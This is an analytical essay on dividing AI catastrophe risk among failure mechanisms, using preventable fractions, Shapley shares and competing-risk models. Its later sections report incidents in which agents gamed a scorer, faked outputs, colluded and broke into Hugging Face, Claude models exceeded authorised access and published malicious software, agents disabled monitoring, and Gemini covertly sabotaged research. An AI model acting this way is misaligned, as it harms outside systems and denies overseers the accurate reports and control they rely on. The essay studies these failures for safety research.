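Better forecasters would settle some disagreements about AI risk, but two people who expect the same future can still divide the risk differently, as in the story of the stolen AI agent. Epidemiologists have a similar problem, because smoking, diet and high blood pressure may all contribute to the same death. Their methods make clear what each kind of percentage measures, though they don't produce one correct set of shares.

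### Why one mechanism is rarely enough

A single AI catastrophe can involve several failure mechanisms, though short accounts of AI risk tend to present them as alternatives. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry about two broad paths to catastrophe: people turning AI into a weapon, and people losing control of it. One of the article's examples, a rogue AI that develops biological weapons for malicious people, fits both paths. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the example of a sudden loss of control is a superintelligent system that creates bioweapons, builds drones and wipes out humanity. Either better defences against engineered pathogens or better alignment might prevent that catastrophe.

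The worst catastrophes probably need the most causes. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an AI process that devastated the world's institutions would not cause extinction without another mechanism that killed all the survivors, since people can live without many features of modern civilisation. A single failure might do $100 billion of damage, but anyone describing a path to extinction usually also has to explain why nobody noticed the danger, how the system or its users got the means to kill everyone, and why nobody stopped them.

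### How much would vanish without one mechanism?

A mechanism's preventable fraction is the part of the risk that would vanish if someone removed that mechanism and left everything else as it was. Epidemiologists call this the attributable fraction. If P(C) is the probability of a catastrophe, and P(C without M) is its probability in a world without mechanism M, then:

preventable fraction of M = [P(C) − P(C without M)] / P(C)

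Levine's *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (2007) defines the second probability as the risk among people without the risk factor, such as non-smokers. That comparison can mislead when the two groups also differ in other ways. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell, 2020) points out that a careless analyst could conclude that visits to the doctor cause heart disease. The paper instead compares the real world with an imaginary one in which the risk factor never existed. For AI catastrophes, researchers can only make imaginary comparisons, because they can't observe a world without misuse.

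Imagine 100 futures in which AI causes a catastrophe, and suppose an investigator knows exactly what each one required:

- In 50 futures, a system learned the wrong goal and deceived its developers without being detected. Both were necessary.
- In 20 futures, people misused an AI system, and no other mechanism was necessary.
- In 30 futures, people misused a system that a company had released too early because of a race. The misuse and the race pressure were both necessary.

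Removing goal misgeneralization would prevent 50 catastrophes, and so would removing undetected deception. Removing misuse would also prevent 50 (20 + 30), while removing race pressure would prevent 30. The preventable fractions are 50%, 50%, 50% and 30%, which sum to 180%. The total exceeds 100% because 80 of the catastrophes could be prevented by either of two changes, so they are counted twice.

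Our World in Data's *Why isn’t it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) gives a medical example with five imaginary deaths. Removing hepatitis C would have prevented 60% of the deaths, and so would removing smoking. Removing both would have prevented 80%, not 120%, so at least two of the five people would have survived with either change alone. For the same reason, preventable fractions of 50% and 30% don't imply that the remaining 20% has some unknown cause.

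A large preventable fraction may reflect a broad definition. In Levine's extreme example, someone could attribute 100% of breast cancer to being over the age of 15. Likewise, "advances in AI" has a preventable fraction of 100% for AI catastrophes, but knowing this doesn't help anyone make AI safer. A survey that defines race pressure as any commercial motive will probably find a larger preventable fraction for it than one that counts only a close contest between two companies.

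Levine's main objection is that a preventable fraction means little unless someone can describe how to remove the cause. In her example, persuading people to eat better and exercise would affect their health very differently from mass liposuction, even if both reduced obesity equally. Race pressure raises the same problem. Governments could end a race with a treaty, or one company could end it by driving its rivals out of business, which might give that company a dangerous amount of power. The 30% figure for race pressure is based on the assumption that whatever ends the race has no other effects.

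### Making the shares sum to 100%

The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it together. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, for example, applies it to biology by treating the parts of a system as players. Researchers disable different combinations of parts, measure how well the system still works, and use the results to calculate each part's contribution.

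To apply this to AI risk, one can imagine removing the mechanisms one at a time in a random order and counting how many more catastrophes each removal prevents. A mechanism's Shapley share is its average over all possible orders. If there are n mechanisms, and v(S) is the fraction of catastrophes prevented by removing a set of mechanisms S, then:

Shapley share of M = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and M) − v(S)]

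The sum covers every set S of the other mechanisms, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of mechanisms in S. The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every smaller whole number down to 1, so 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, the number of ways to order four mechanisms. 0! is defined as 1. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the mechanisms in S come before M. The second is the extra fraction of catastrophes that removing M prevents once the mechanisms in S have been removed.

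Ferguson and colleagues use the same kind of average for strokes. Their ten risk factors can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so they calculate the average from a random sample of orders and suggest using at least 1,000.

The shares for the 100 futures can be calculated by hand. Removing goal misgeneralization prevents 50 catastrophes in the half of the 24 orders where it comes before undetected deception, and none in the other half, because removing deception has already prevented them. Its average is therefore 25, and deception has the same average. Removing misuse always prevents 20 catastrophes, and it prevents another 30 in the half of the orders where it comes before race pressure, for an average of 20 + 15 = 35. Race pressure gets the remaining 15.

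Another way to make the shares add up to 100% is to divide the total according to the order of the effects, as Mason and Tu (2008) propose in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*. One simple version assigns each catastrophe entirely to its earliest cause, while survey respondents who are asked for the cause closest to the harm assign it entirely to the last one. In the table, the wrong goal is assumed to come before the deception, and race pressure before the misuse.

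| Mechanism | Preventable fraction | Shapley share | Share by earliest cause | Share by last cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralization | 50% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Undetected deception | 50% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Misuse | 50% | 35% | 20% | 50% |
| Race pressure | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0% |
| Total | 180% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Race pressure gets 15%, 30% or 0% in the three columns that sum to 100%, although all three describe the same 100 futures. Two experts may therefore agree completely about what will happen even if one gives race pressure 30% and the other gives it 0%.

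The Shapley value has a good claim to be the fairest of these divisions. It is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The shares sum to the fraction of catastrophes that removing all the mechanisms would prevent.
- Two mechanisms whose removal always has the same effect get equal shares.
- A mechanism whose removal never prevents anything gets zero.
- If someone divides the catastrophes into two groups and works out each group's contributions separately, the results add up to the contributions for all of them.

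Still, a fair division among players may not describe the causes accurately. There is no group of 25 futures in which goal misgeneralization was the only cause. Levine agrees with the statistician Oscar Kempthorne that it is meaningless to divide causality among forces that produce an outcome together.

Shapley shares also depend on the list of mechanisms. Suppose someone splits undetected deception into deceiving the testers and deceiving the managers, both of which were necessary in all 50 futures. Three mechanisms now divide those futures equally, so goal misgeneralization's share falls from 25% to about 17%. Its preventable fraction is still 50%, because removing it would prevent the same catastrophes as before.

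### When either cause would be enough

Now suppose that the 20 futures with misuse alone had a second danger. In each, terrorists use an AI system to release a pathogen that causes the catastrophe. Elsewhere, a system that has learned the wrong goal is a few days away from an equally deadly attack that requires no deception. Preventing catastrophe in these 20 futures would now require removing both misuse and goal misgeneralization.

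The preventable fraction for misuse falls from 50% to 30%, even though people still misuse AI in the same 50 futures and cause the same deaths. Levine cites a similar point by the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins, who showed that the attributable fraction usually greatly underestimates how many cases a factor helped cause. If every catastrophe had a backup cause of this kind, every mechanism would have a preventable fraction of zero, including the dangerous ones.

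The Shapley shares change too. In these 20 futures, only the later of the two removals prevents the catastrophe, so misuse and goal misgeneralization are each credited with 10. Misuse's overall share falls from 35% to 25%, and goal misgeneralization's rises from 25% to 35%.

But two mechanisms would also get 10 each if both were necessary in all 20 futures. The Shapley shares are therefore the same in two situations that call for different action. Removing just one mechanism prevents the catastrophe if both are necessary, but not if either is enough to cause it.

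Even the preventable fractions can't always distinguish these situations. Suppose experts agree that removing misalignment would prevent 50% of catastrophes, removing misuse would prevent 50%, and removing both would prevent all of them. These numbers would fit if half the catastrophes required only misalignment and the other half only misuse. They would also fit if half required both and the other half would happen with either one alone.

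*Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* describes the same difficulty in a different subject, where two factors have four unknown contributions but only three measurable totals. A survey of AI risk would need a fourth question, such as how many catastrophes would require both misalignment and misuse.

### Common causes

A common cause makes two or more mechanisms more likely. Race pressure is a plausible example, since a company in a hurry may neglect both testing and security.

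In the original 100 futures, race pressure contributes only to misuse. Suppose that in 20 of the 50 futures with deception, the developers would have caught the system if a race hadn't cut their testing short. The preventable fraction for race pressure then rises from 30% to 50%. Its Shapley share rises from 15% to about 22%, because race pressure now gets a third of the credit for those 20 futures. An expert who thinks only about the final steps before a catastrophe could miss this contribution.

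Ferguson and colleagues discuss the same issue in medicine. A better diet can lower blood pressure, so improving diets leaves less for blood pressure treatment to achieve. They warn that ignoring how risk factors affect one another can badly bias the calculations, although averaging over all the orders may cancel out some of the error.

Common causes also affect how probabilities combine. The experts in the Delphi study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But if they all depended on one common cause, so that either all happened or none did, the chance would be 10%.

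Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high probability of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't assess that probability and the outcomes are likely to be correlated. One reason to expect a correlation is that a single AI model can enable cyberattacks, produce disinformation and speed up weapons development, as they point out. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also advises against combining the probabilities into one figure.

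Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that weapons and dangerous capabilities overlap, and that their classification "forced distinct labels" on risks that interact.

Overlapping causes complicate estimates of what safeguards could achieve. The experts thought cost-effective measures would lower the probability of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, 10 for competition between developers, and 8 for misalignment. These reductions sum to 37 points, but the total risk might fall by much less because the same success can be counted more than once. If better safeguards stopped one company from hastily releasing a system that could design pathogens, it might count under three of the four headings.

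### When one catastrophe prevents another

Competing risks are risks where one event removes the chance of another, as a war that killed everyone would remove the chance of a later AI takeover. To put this formally, let T be the date on which a mechanism would cause a permanent catastrophe if nothing else had caused one before then. The mechanism with the earliest date is the one that actually causes the catastrophe, so:

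share of M = P(M has the earliest T | at least one T falls within the period)

Suppose misuse can cause a permanent catastrophe only in the 2030s and an AI takeover can happen only in the 2040s. If humanity reaches the 2040s, the chance of a takeover is 20%. The table compares a world where misuse is fairly unlikely to cause a catastrophe with one where it is much more likely to.

| | Less dangerous misuse | More dangerous misuse |
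|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe through misuse | 10% | 40% |
| Catastrophe through takeover | 90% × 20% = 18% | 60% × 20% = 12% |
| Total risk | 28% | 52% |
| Takeover's conditional share | 64% | 23% |

Takeover's share falls from 64% to 23%, but the AI systems of the 2040s are just as dangerous in both worlds.

Removing misuse in the more dangerous world reduces the total risk from 52% to 20%, a fall of 32 points instead of 40. The other 8 points become takeover risk, because they cover cases where misuse would have destroyed humanity before a takeover could happen. In *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research*, Wang (2026) makes a similar point about malaria, which accounts for 1.9% of the world's health loss in one widely used set of estimates. Eliminating malaria wouldn't reduce the total by exactly 1.9%, because some of the people who avoided it would have road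 accidents or develop diabetes.

In the more dangerous world, the preventable fractions are 32/52 = 62% for misuse and 12/52 = 23% for takeover, which sum to 85%. Joint causes raise the total above 100%, while competing risks and backup causes lower it below 100%. These effects can cancel out and leave a total close to 100%.

Only a permanent catastrophe can completely rule out a later one. An attack that killed a million people would leave billions alive to face a later takeover. The attack might frighten governments into regulating AI, or leave them too weak to do so.

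### Small harms that combine

Some researchers think that lesser harms could combine to cause a catastrophe. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a future in which AI causes several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment. These harms interact, do much more damage than the sum of what each would have done alone, and result in an existential catastrophe.

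The harms interact mainly by damaging society's ability to solve problems. Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest that weakens governments. Responding to repeated attacks could use up staff and money, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people could buy protection from many of the harms and so have less reason to address them, while disinformation could make it harder for everyone else to agree on what to do.

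An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to divide a catastrophe among several causes. Suppose society collapses when the harm passes 50 units. Cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment would each do 10 units of harm alone, any two would do 25, and all three would do 60. Removing any one of them would prevent the collapse, so each has a preventable fraction of 100%. If more powerful AI tripled the harm in every case, any two causes would do 75 units, so removing one would no longer prevent the collapse and every preventable fraction would be zero. Each cause's Shapley share would be a third in both scenarios.

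Bales also argues that a polycrisis makes an AI takeover more plausible. Powerful people might already have given AI systems so much control that the systems would need less ability and less desire for power to seize the rest. A weakened society would also find it harder to recognise the danger and respond. A survey might count the resulting catastrophe as misalignment, even if it could not have happened without years of unemployment and disinformation beforehand.

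Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales gives the example of a dramatic AI accident that leads to careful regulation. He sets such cases aside to focus on how things could go badly wrong, and he claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve more study. His argument supports including interactions in a threat model, but he gives no probability for a polycrisis.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative catastrophe builds up through smaller disruptions that make society more fragile, until it collapses permanently because of an event it could once have survived. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission does little harm but the total may do irreversible damage.

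Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and other misinformation have made rational public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. If one more cyberattack then caused the final collapse, respondents to a survey that asked for the cause closest to the harm would assign the whole catastrophe to misuse. But society might have been so fragile that, without the attack, a financial crash or a bad harvest would have destroyed it a year later. The preventable fraction for the attack could then be close to zero. This thought experiment can't show how likely such a collapse is, but it shows that the final event may explain little of a catastrophe.

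The idea that AI could weaken society in many ways at once also helps explain why some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought AI was becoming "entangled with every catastrophic pathway".

But AI can be part of a catastrophe without being necessary for it. Almost any war this century will involve electricity, but few people would attribute the deaths to it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause and a 10% chance of one that involves AI. AI then plays a part in 67% of the risk. If she thinks half of the catastrophes involving AI would have happened without it, AI's preventable fraction is only 5/15, or 33%. Two forecasters could agree about everything that will happen and still report different shares, one 67% and the other 33%.

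### The case for exclusive categories

There is still a good case for assigning each catastrophe to a single category. The Global Burden of Disease study, the source of the malaria figure that Wang discusses, assigns every death to one cause. If someone dies with both HIV and tuberculosis, the death counts under HIV. The totals therefore match the number of people who died, and nobody can make a problem look bigger by counting the same deaths twice. Wang accepts that this makes the estimates easy to understand. Survey respondents would probably also find it easier to divide 100 futures among four categories than to imagine removing four mechanisms in 24 different orders.

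Some overlaps are also too small to matter. If misalignment and misuse were both necessary in four of 100 futures, moving those four from one category to the other would change each share by four percentage points. In the 2020 survey of AI risk scenarios, the shares that experts assigned to the same scenario differed by far more than that.

A designer can also reduce overlap by grouping causes that tend to coincide. In the original 100 futures, goal misgeneralization and undetected deception always occur together, so they can be combined as misalignment. Race pressure appears only with misuse, so those futures count as misuse. Misalignment and misuse then each account for 50% of the futures, with no overlap. This may be enough for someone who only wants to know how much of the risk involves misaligned systems.

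The drawback is that race pressure disappears from the results, even though removing it would prevent 30 catastrophes. Wang makes a similar complaint about the disease estimates. Because they assign all health loss to causes close to the body, such as infections and cancers, none is left to assign to earlier causes, such as smoking or poor education. She suggests parallel versions that divide the same health loss by different sets of causes. A survey of AI risk could do this too, by asking experts to divide the same 100 futures once by the final step and again by the earlier condition that did most to make that step possible. Each set of answers would sum to 100%, and race pressure could be counted in the second.

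## Can experiments and real incidents show which mechanism is at work?

Researchers can look for failure mechanisms directly, as well as survey people's beliefs about them. They can set up an experiment in which only one mechanism could explain the result, or investigate a real incident. Experiments usually show causes more clearly, though in small or artificial settings. Real incidents tend to have several causes, and investigators often can't rerun them to see which ones mattered.

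### Experiments on one mechanism

The early demonstrations of goal misgeneralization identified the mechanism by ruling out others. In the video game with the coin, the reward was correct and the agent kept its skills, so the remaining explanation is that it learned the wrong goal. Its behaviour doesn't show which wrong goal it learned, because "reach the end of the level" and "keep moving right" would both take it past the coin.

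Researchers can't easily do the same with a large language model. Its training combines a huge amount of text with human ratings and automatic scores, and nobody can check that all of this feedback was correct.

The investment fund experiment by Arike and colleagues separated drift during operation from drift through further training. The models had finished training before the run began, so only the length of the run or the material they read could have changed their behaviour. But the models' trades don't show whether their aim changed. A model that still aimed to minimise emissions, but misjudged which investments would do so, could have made the same trades.

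It is harder to show that specification gaming in training leads to worse behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI looked for such a link after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It searched the training records of the main model involved and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. Attempts to exploit the surrounding computer system had also become more common, particularly when the tools the model expected weren't working. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time, and received a reward.

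This fits the idea that rewarded cheating spreads. But the model was also becoming more capable during training, which could have increased both kinds of behaviour. To separate these explanations, a company could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, closing the loopholes for only one, and then compare the copies on unfamiliar tasks.

### How much of the error is consistent?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, come closest to measuring a mechanism's share in an experiment. They ask how much of an AI system's error comes from consistently producing the wrong result, as one would expect from a system with the wrong goal, and how much comes from inconsistency. They use a standard statistical formula:

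error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the system's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the proportion of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a model writes a program that scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. The table compares two models, one whose programs usually pass and one whose programs usually fail.

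| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |

Hägele and colleagues generally asked the models each question at least 30 times. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became.

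The team also compared attempts at the same question, because hard questions take longer and difficulty alone might have explained this result. The longer half of the attempts were considerably more incoherent than the shorter half, although about equally accurate.

Model size had a less regular effect. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained models of different sizes to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. The team interprets this to mean that larger models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

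Based on this evidence, Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems' failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, malfunctions should account for more of the risk and scheming for less.

But their measure can't distinguish all the mechanisms. A system that deliberately sabotaged one attempt in ten, chosen at random to avoid suspicion, would have an error-incoherence of 90% in the example above. The team also believes that the training objectives closely matched the intended ones, which would have given specification gaming little chance to appear in these tasks. Where the objectives don't match, Hägele and colleagues worry that the faulty one would cause a growing share of the error as more capable models eliminated the other sources. Their results therefore count against scheming more than against specification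 gaming.

### What incident reports record

Incident reports cover a much wider range of failures. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 incidents. Hoffmann identified six mechanisms from over 200 cases that CSET had already analysed, then checked them against a random sample of 200.

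| Mechanism | How the harm happens |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build a system for a harmful purpose |
| AI misuse | Users do harm with a system against its developers' intentions |
| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack makes a system behave harmfully |
| AI failures | A system makes errors, malfunctions or is biased |
| Failures of human oversight | People and the system they work with fail as a team |
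| Integration harm | Using a system in a particular setting has harmful side effects |

The first three are intentional and the others are not. These categories help trace harm to developers, users or the setting, but they don't separate the forms of misalignment. Specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and scheming could all count as AI failures.

Even these broad categories can be hard to apply. Hoffmann notes that people outside a company often can't tell whether someone misused an existing model or built one to do harm. Intentions also range from honest accidents to reckless disregard of obvious dangers. Hoffmann counts cases as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent, and a different rule would give different totals. Several mechanisms can also operate at once, for example when someone attacks a system to misuse it.

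The database depends on journalists, who favour striking stories and topics already in the news. Hoffmann suspects that it contains too few cases of integration harm compared with misuse. It also leaves out harms that build up gradually, such as the effect of overreliance on AI in education.

Past incidents are an especially poor guide to rare catastrophes. If one incident in 10,000 became a catastrophe, there would be an 89% chance of seeing none among 1,200 incidents (0.9999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.89). The most common mechanism may also not be the most likely to lead to catastrophe. Suppose misuse causes 60 of every 100 incidents and AI failures cause 40, but one misuse incident in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe, compared with one AI failure in 100. Misuse would then cause only 0.06/(0.06 + 0.40) = 13% of the catastrophes.

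The systems in these incidents may also differ from those that could take over, which would have to be far more capable. Hoffmann finds that harm so far has been only weakly connected to how capable the models were, and many cases involved single-purpose systems. The database is also unlikely to include successful scheming, since people can't report scheming until someone notices it.

### Three explanations for the Hugging Face break-in

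The break-in at Hugging Face is better documented than most incidents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, examines the agents' motives using about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning.

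The agents' motives fit specification gaming. Many had concluded that their task was impossible, but they still wanted a passing score. They soon worked out how to generate the correct answers, but believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had found them. According to METR, they broke into Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They wanted to get around that check, but OpenAI hadn't included one.

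OpenAI also blames reward hacking, but describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face came to a similar conclusion. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the METR investigation lists finding solutions among the agents' other motives. Both motives are forms of specification gaming, but they call for different remedies. Keeping the answers off the internet would do little to stop an agent that already had the answer and wanted to know how to disguise its source.

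Some of the behaviour suggests broader misalignment. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. METR found that they joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, which an agent interested only in its own score would have had no reason to do.

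OpenAI traces this cooperation to training. It had trained models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they generalised this to unofficial channels. That resembles goal misgeneralization, since helping other agents was useful in the setting where the models learned it but harmful elsewhere. But training also directly rewarded some unofficial cooperation, so the feedback was partly at fault.

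The evidence for scheming is weaker. At least 7% of the records contained outputs agents had faked, but the fakes METR found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automatic scorer. Agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Someone who counts an automatic scorer as an overseer might still call this scheming, though the agents were pursuing a score rather than an aim they had hidden since training.

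The break-in also counts against a strong version of the "hot mess" theory, because hundreds of agents worked towards the same unintended aim for days. Most of them ran on a newer model than those Hägele and colleagues tested.

There is strong evidence of organisational failure too. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

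(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

OpenAI had also received warnings. In May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, an alert led staff to similar activity, but they decided the test could continue. After a more serious compromise of OpenAI's own systems caused an outage, the company made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July.

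California sued OpenAI in November after the Hugging Face hack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Xinhua reports that Bonta also alleges OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 to the public. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

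Both sides have a stake in how the cause is described. A company facing a lawsuit benefits if people see the event as an unlucky combination of circumstances or an industry-wide problem, and OpenAI calls it a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" in its report. Bonta has to show that the company did something wrong. His complaint combines organisational failure with misalignment, accusing OpenAI of developing models that cheat, ignore instructions and try to deceive their monitors.

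Competition is also a plausible reason for continuing tests after a warning. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes AI leaders who believe they can't safely slow the race on their own. But no published evidence shows that race pressure influenced the staff who decided to continue. OpenAI did pause parts of its model development after the break-in.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What might have prevented the break-in |
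|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The agents wanted to fool the scorer | Removing the impossible tasks |
| Broader misalignment | The agents knew the attack was out of bounds and helped one another anyway | Training that made agents respect limits |
| Organisational failure | OpenAI missed several warnings | Better isolation and monitoring |

If any of these changes would have been enough, all three mechanisms have a preventable fraction of 100% for this event.

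In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran the same test with the instructions and software that it uses in its products, and its models' tendency to compromise computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the bare test setting contributed a great deal to the behavior. It doesn't rule out misalignment, because a well-aligned system shouldn't need a reminder not to attack another company.

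No one outside OpenAI could run similar tests on the main model. METR couldn't query it, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, complained that the investigators apparently couldn't run experiments that removed one factor at a time. Another reader argued that the test itself was a significant cause of the behaviour, because it told models to hack and then gave them tasks they couldn't complete.

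### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

Anthropic ran such experiments on its own incidents. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In July 2026, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures than misalignment. The models had repeatedly written that everything around them was simulated, so they seemed to have made an honest mistake. After a longer investigation, the company concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning that favours evidence for carrying on, and it considers both to be forms of misalignment.

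In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points in the original record, changed what it saw, and compared the results. They also showed the evidence to fresh copies of the model.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Fresh copies saw each piece of evidence separately | They judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the original model had clearly said so for about 1% of its actions |
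| The model saw stronger signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to its plan | It acknowledged this possibility 88% of the time instead of 11%, but went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases |
| The model read an explicit statement that it had reached the real internet | It never continued by the original route, although it looked for a simulated alternative 22% of the time |
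| The model received a reminder to stay within its task | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before the action, and 40% if it came three turns earlier |

If a mistaken belief had caused the behaviour, correcting the belief should have stopped it. The second test changed the model's statements about its surroundings but had little effect on its actions, which is evidence against this explanation. The third result also makes indifference to real harm look less likely, since the model stopped once the evidence was unambiguous. The last test suggests that the model's own recent actions influence it more than its instructions do.

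These results have limits. The model was continuing a record that already contained its earlier misbehaviour, the edits may have looked artificial, and Anthropic relied on other AI models to classify many of the answers. Its tools for examining the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that what the model wrote differed from what it represented internally.

An outwardly similar incident involving another model, Claude Opus 4.7, seems to have had a different cause. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A mistaken belief about permission therefore explains more of this case, though Anthropic still considers the model reckless for failing to check.

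The models' training also seems to differ from the training behind the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training records, but it didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks didn't directly reward it. OpenAI, by contrast, found that cheating increased during training. Anthropic hasn't identified a single root cause for the biased reasoning, and it believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. The original diagnosis of operational failure was therefore partly right but incomplete.

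### When concealment has several explanations

Other cases are ambiguous because the same action can have several motives. California's complaint cites a case that OpenAI reported in October 2026. According to Boone, the company had discovered that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

An agent might disable monitoring because it is over-persistent and removes whatever blocks its task, or because it is scheming and wants to act unobserved later. If it then denied doing so, that would fit scheming better, but a model that had learned to report whatever sounded like success could also make a false denial. Researchers could learn more by placing the monitor where it doesn't interfere with the task, because an agent that disabled it anyway would have a reason other than removing an obstacle.

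*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* cites evidence that models sometimes change their behavior because of how it will affect later versions produced by further training, and that in some cases they describe these as future versions of themselves.

Most accounts of scheming include this kind of reasoning, but a model could also use it to protect the goals its developers intended. Graders couldn't distinguish the two cases by performance alone, because a model protecting its goals would try to give the answers that training rewards whether those goals were good or bad.

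Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always show which mechanism is at work either. OpenAI found that by the end of one phase of training, models in some scenarios reasoned so elaborately about tests and grading that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being evaluated. A model could also correctly recognise that researchers were testing its alignment, but wrongly conclude that they would reward it for following dangerous instructions. Its answer would then reflect a mistake about the grading as much as a lack of concern for safety.

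A system can also hide its actions because it objects to its task, rather than to raise a score or gain power. Anthropic describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to the research it was helping with. It secretly made part of the procedure ineffective, let the run appear successful, and admitted this only when asked directly. Several other models also interfered without permission but disclosed what they had done.

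METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by rating incidents on two aspects of behaviour: how far an agent knowingly went beyond its limits, and what it did to avoid detection. Investigators can agree on these ratings without agreeing on a mechanism. But the Gemini case and a case of scheming for power could receive the same ratings, so the ratings can't show which mechanism was at work.

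### Tests that would separate the mechanisms

A behaviour helps to identify a mechanism only if it is more likely under that mechanism than under the alternatives. For two possible explanations, A and B:

odds of A after the observation = odds of A before it × P(observation | A) / P(observation | B)

Suppose an investigator thinks there is an 80% chance that an agent disabled its monitoring through over-persistence and a 20% chance that it was scheming. If both kinds of agent would certainly disable a monitor that was in their way, seeing this happen doesn't change her estimate. She then tests the agent with a monitor that isn't in its way, which she expects an over-persistent agent to disable 5% of the time and a scheming one 60% of the time. If it does so, the probability of scheming rises to

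(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 75%

If it leaves the monitor alone, the probability falls to about 10%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why one well-chosen test can be more informative than many further reports of the original behaviour.

Different tests would help with different mechanisms:

| Test | Result to look for |
|---|---|
| Close a loophole and tell the system that cheating no longer raises its score | Specification gaming should stop, while a wrongly learned goal may persist |
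| Repeat the same task many times | Random errors should vary, while a wrong goal should usually produce the same kind of failure |
| Correct a false belief about the situation | Behaviour caused by an honest mistake should stop |
| Give the task to a fresh copy with no memory of the run | Drift that developed during the run should disappear |
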